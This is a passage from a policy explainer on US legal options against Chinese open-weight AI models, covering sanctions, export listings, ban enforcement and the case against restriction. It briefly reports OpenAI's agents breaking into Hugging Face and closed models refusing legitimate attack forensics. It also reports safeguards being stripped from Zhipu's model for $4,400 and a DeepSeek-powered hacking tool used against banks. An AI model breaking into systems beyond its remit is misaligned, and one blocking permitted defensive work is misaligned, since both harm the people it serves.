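The legal risk to someone who only uses the resulting weights appears small, though courts haven't settled the question. Terms of use are a contract between an American developer and its account holders. A delivery company that downloads Kimi K3 took no part in Moonshot's alleged breach of that contract. Copyright is also a weak basis for a claim, because American law protects works by human authors, and a chatbot's answers generally don't qualify.

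Trade-secret law carries more risk. It can apply to someone who uses a secret and has reason to know that another person obtained it improperly. After the advisory, a large company would find it harder to claim it had no reason to know. But the American developer would have to show that answers it sold to the public contained secrets, and that the company was using those secrets by running the model, and neither would be easy to show. If such a claim succeeded, the user would probably bear the loss, since the Apache and MIT licences provide the model without a warranty.

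So far the authorities have focused on the developers. The agencies asked American AI companies to detect distillation, alter their responses to suspected offenders and share intelligence. Bot Mutiny, which read the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law. Representative Bill Huizenga's H.R. 8283 also targets foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models, according to *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, an article on the news site PixelMind AI.

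Sanctions would have a larger effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that they were "on the table". Full Treasury sanctions on Moonshot would generally forbid Americans to do business with it, so hosts could no longer pay it a share of their revenue from K3. A company with a free copy of an older Kimi model would be in a better position, because it is unclear whether sanctions law covers downloads, but it would still want legal advice.

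### What does Zhipu's place on the Entity List mean?

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. The list mainly restricts what people may send to a company. When the department added seven South-East Asian companies in November 2026, for example, it required a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", the American export regulations, with a "presumption of denial" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). A company that wants to ship American chips to a listed firm therefore needs a licence it will probably not get.

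Downloading GLM moves a file in the opposite direction, from Zhipu to the user, so the listing doesn't by itself prohibit it. Two press accounts, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) and one in SiliconANGLE, say instead that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively block Americans from using their technology or models without a licence. But since the listing, CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, has tested GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face, an American company, openly ran the same model on its own hardware in July 2026.

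Users can still break the rules by what they send to Zhipu. An engineer who wants help with a fault might send it unpublished American source code or technical data, which could count as an export that needs a licence. Using Zhipu's own API carries the same risk, because every prompt goes to Zhipu. A company that downloads the weights and never contacts the developer avoids most of this risk. Some banks and cloud companies may still refuse to deal with a listed company's products, to be safe.

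Other developers could join Zhipu on the US export blacklist. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a government committee has approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration has held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November, the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba over suspected chip diversion, not over Qwen (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

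Alibaba itself has been on a different list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies, since June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). The register limits what the Pentagon may buy but doesn't stop private companies from using Qwen. Being listed can still damage a company's reputation and raise the prospect of tougher sanctions, according to Liu (2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Alibaba rejects the military-company label.

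### Is this Huawei again?

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small and rural carriers kept buying after a congressional committee warned about it in 2012. According to IANS, they warn against waiting until the only option is "another costly rip and replace effort" like the $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

The comparison holds for how the technology spreads. Chinese models are also cheap and good enough, and buyers often don't know they are using one, as Cursor's users didn't. A government that decides to act may first have to spend a long time finding out where the models are in use. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) draws a different parallel, arguing that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the technology around them. That describes Huawei's business in Africa better than Airbnb's use of Qwen, which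 earns Alibaba nothing.

The comparison with Huawei equipment fails on control and on the cost of removal. A carrier needs updates and spare parts from Huawei, and the equipment handles its customers' traffic, whereas a model can run without any connection to its developer. DoorDash's hardest replacement would take up to six months. If five engineers worked on it for all six months at $25,000 each a month, it would cost $750,000, and $5 billion would pay for more than 6,000 such projects. The total would depend on how many models were deeply embedded, which nobody knows.

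Two other precedents resemble open-weight models more closely. The House Committee on Homeland Security mentions the drone maker DJI, whose products spread widely before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. Owners could still fly the drones they had. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, and later to stop its updates. People who kept the program broke no law, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A similar rule for AI would let adopters keep the models they had but cut them off from new ones. Airbnb could keep producing its summaries for years with its existing model, whereas Anysphere would soon need another model to build on.

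### Could anyone enforce a ban on published weights?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern open-weight models, points out that no government can recall weights once they are public. But a ban could still greatly reduce their use. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that people mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which have to obey American law. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen through an American provider, so it would find it hard to keep using the model secretly after a ban.

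A ban would work best on the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs an expensive server, so the government could watch a fairly small number of hosts. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick and runs on a laptop. Anyone who deleted it could easily download it again from a copy stored in another country. Small models would therefore be harder to ban, and they are also the ones people download most.

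Inspectors would then have to recognise a banned model under another name. An unaltered copy is easy to spot from its files, as Rakuten's users showed. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close enough to the original to be identified by a numerical comparison, like the one that exposed Naver's encoder. Distillation doesn't leave this evidence, because it trains a new model with its own weights on the original's answers. The Senate's defence bill would still cover distilled models, so a contractor could sincerely certify that its software was free of Chinese AI and be wrong because a supplier's supplier had trained a model on DeepSeek's answers.

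For this reason, a bill of materials would probably have to come before any broad ban. It would help honest companies find out which models they run, but would do little about dishonest ones unless the government could test their claims.

### How pressure could reach other countries

American restrictions could affect adopters abroad even if no other government passed a law. If Washington ordered Hugging Face and Ollama to remove Qwen and its derivatives, a clinic in Jakarta would have to find the Qwen versions of SEA-LION elsewhere, though copies on its own servers would keep working. US procurement rules would also affect foreign companies that supply the US government. A Singaporean company that sold software to the Pentagon would be safer using the Gemma version of SEA-LION than the Qwen one.

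Washington has more room to act through diplomacy. The State Department has been drawing other governments' attention to Chinese distillation, and the House committees want common rules with allies. Washington could also attach conditions to exports of AI chips, which most countries need more than they need any one model, but none of the bills described above would attach such conditions.

Huawei's case suggests that American pressure can work. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in its 5G networks. In July, after new American export rules had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered operators to remove the company's equipment by 2027. The government feared that Huawei could no longer supply equipment Britain could trust. Export rules can't change weights an adopter already holds, so Washington would have less leverage over a government with its own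 copy of Qwen.

Allies would also have to consider Beijing's response. In spring 2026 China threatened economic retaliation against the European Union over plans to ban Chinese telecoms equipment, according to the House Select Committee on China. A government that banned Qwen to please Washington might therefore lose trade with China.

### The case against restriction

Without Chinese models, American companies could lose a useful tool for responding to cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it said would usually take days. An American open-weight model might also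 have worked, but a company under attack has little time to compare models. Uren opposes an outright ban partly for this reason.

Economists' usual objections to trade barriers also apply. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls a ban "the wrong solution", arguing that it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. The comparison is fair for companies that need the strongest open-weight models, but weaker for work like Airbnb's, because American models of similar size are already free.

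Critics of a ban also question who would benefit. Axios quoted a source close to the administration as saying that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby every three to five months to ban open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Microsoft has an interest in opposing a ban because it sells access to DeepSeek's models. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that opposes prohibiting open weights but concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

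A ban could also hinder security research. CrowdStrike found R1's politically triggered faults by running the weights itself, and outsiders can't examine a closed model as thoroughly. The FIREWALL Act would exempt security research from its limits on federal agencies. A wider ban would need a similar exception for universities and private testers so that they could keep checking models still used elsewhere.

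Limits on legitimate adopters do little to stop criminals from misusing capable models, though that misuse is the strongest reason for restriction. The House report estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cost only $4,400 and cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The report also cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models in banks would not have taken that tool away from the attacker, but it could have stopped the banks from using a similar model to find their own weaknesses first.
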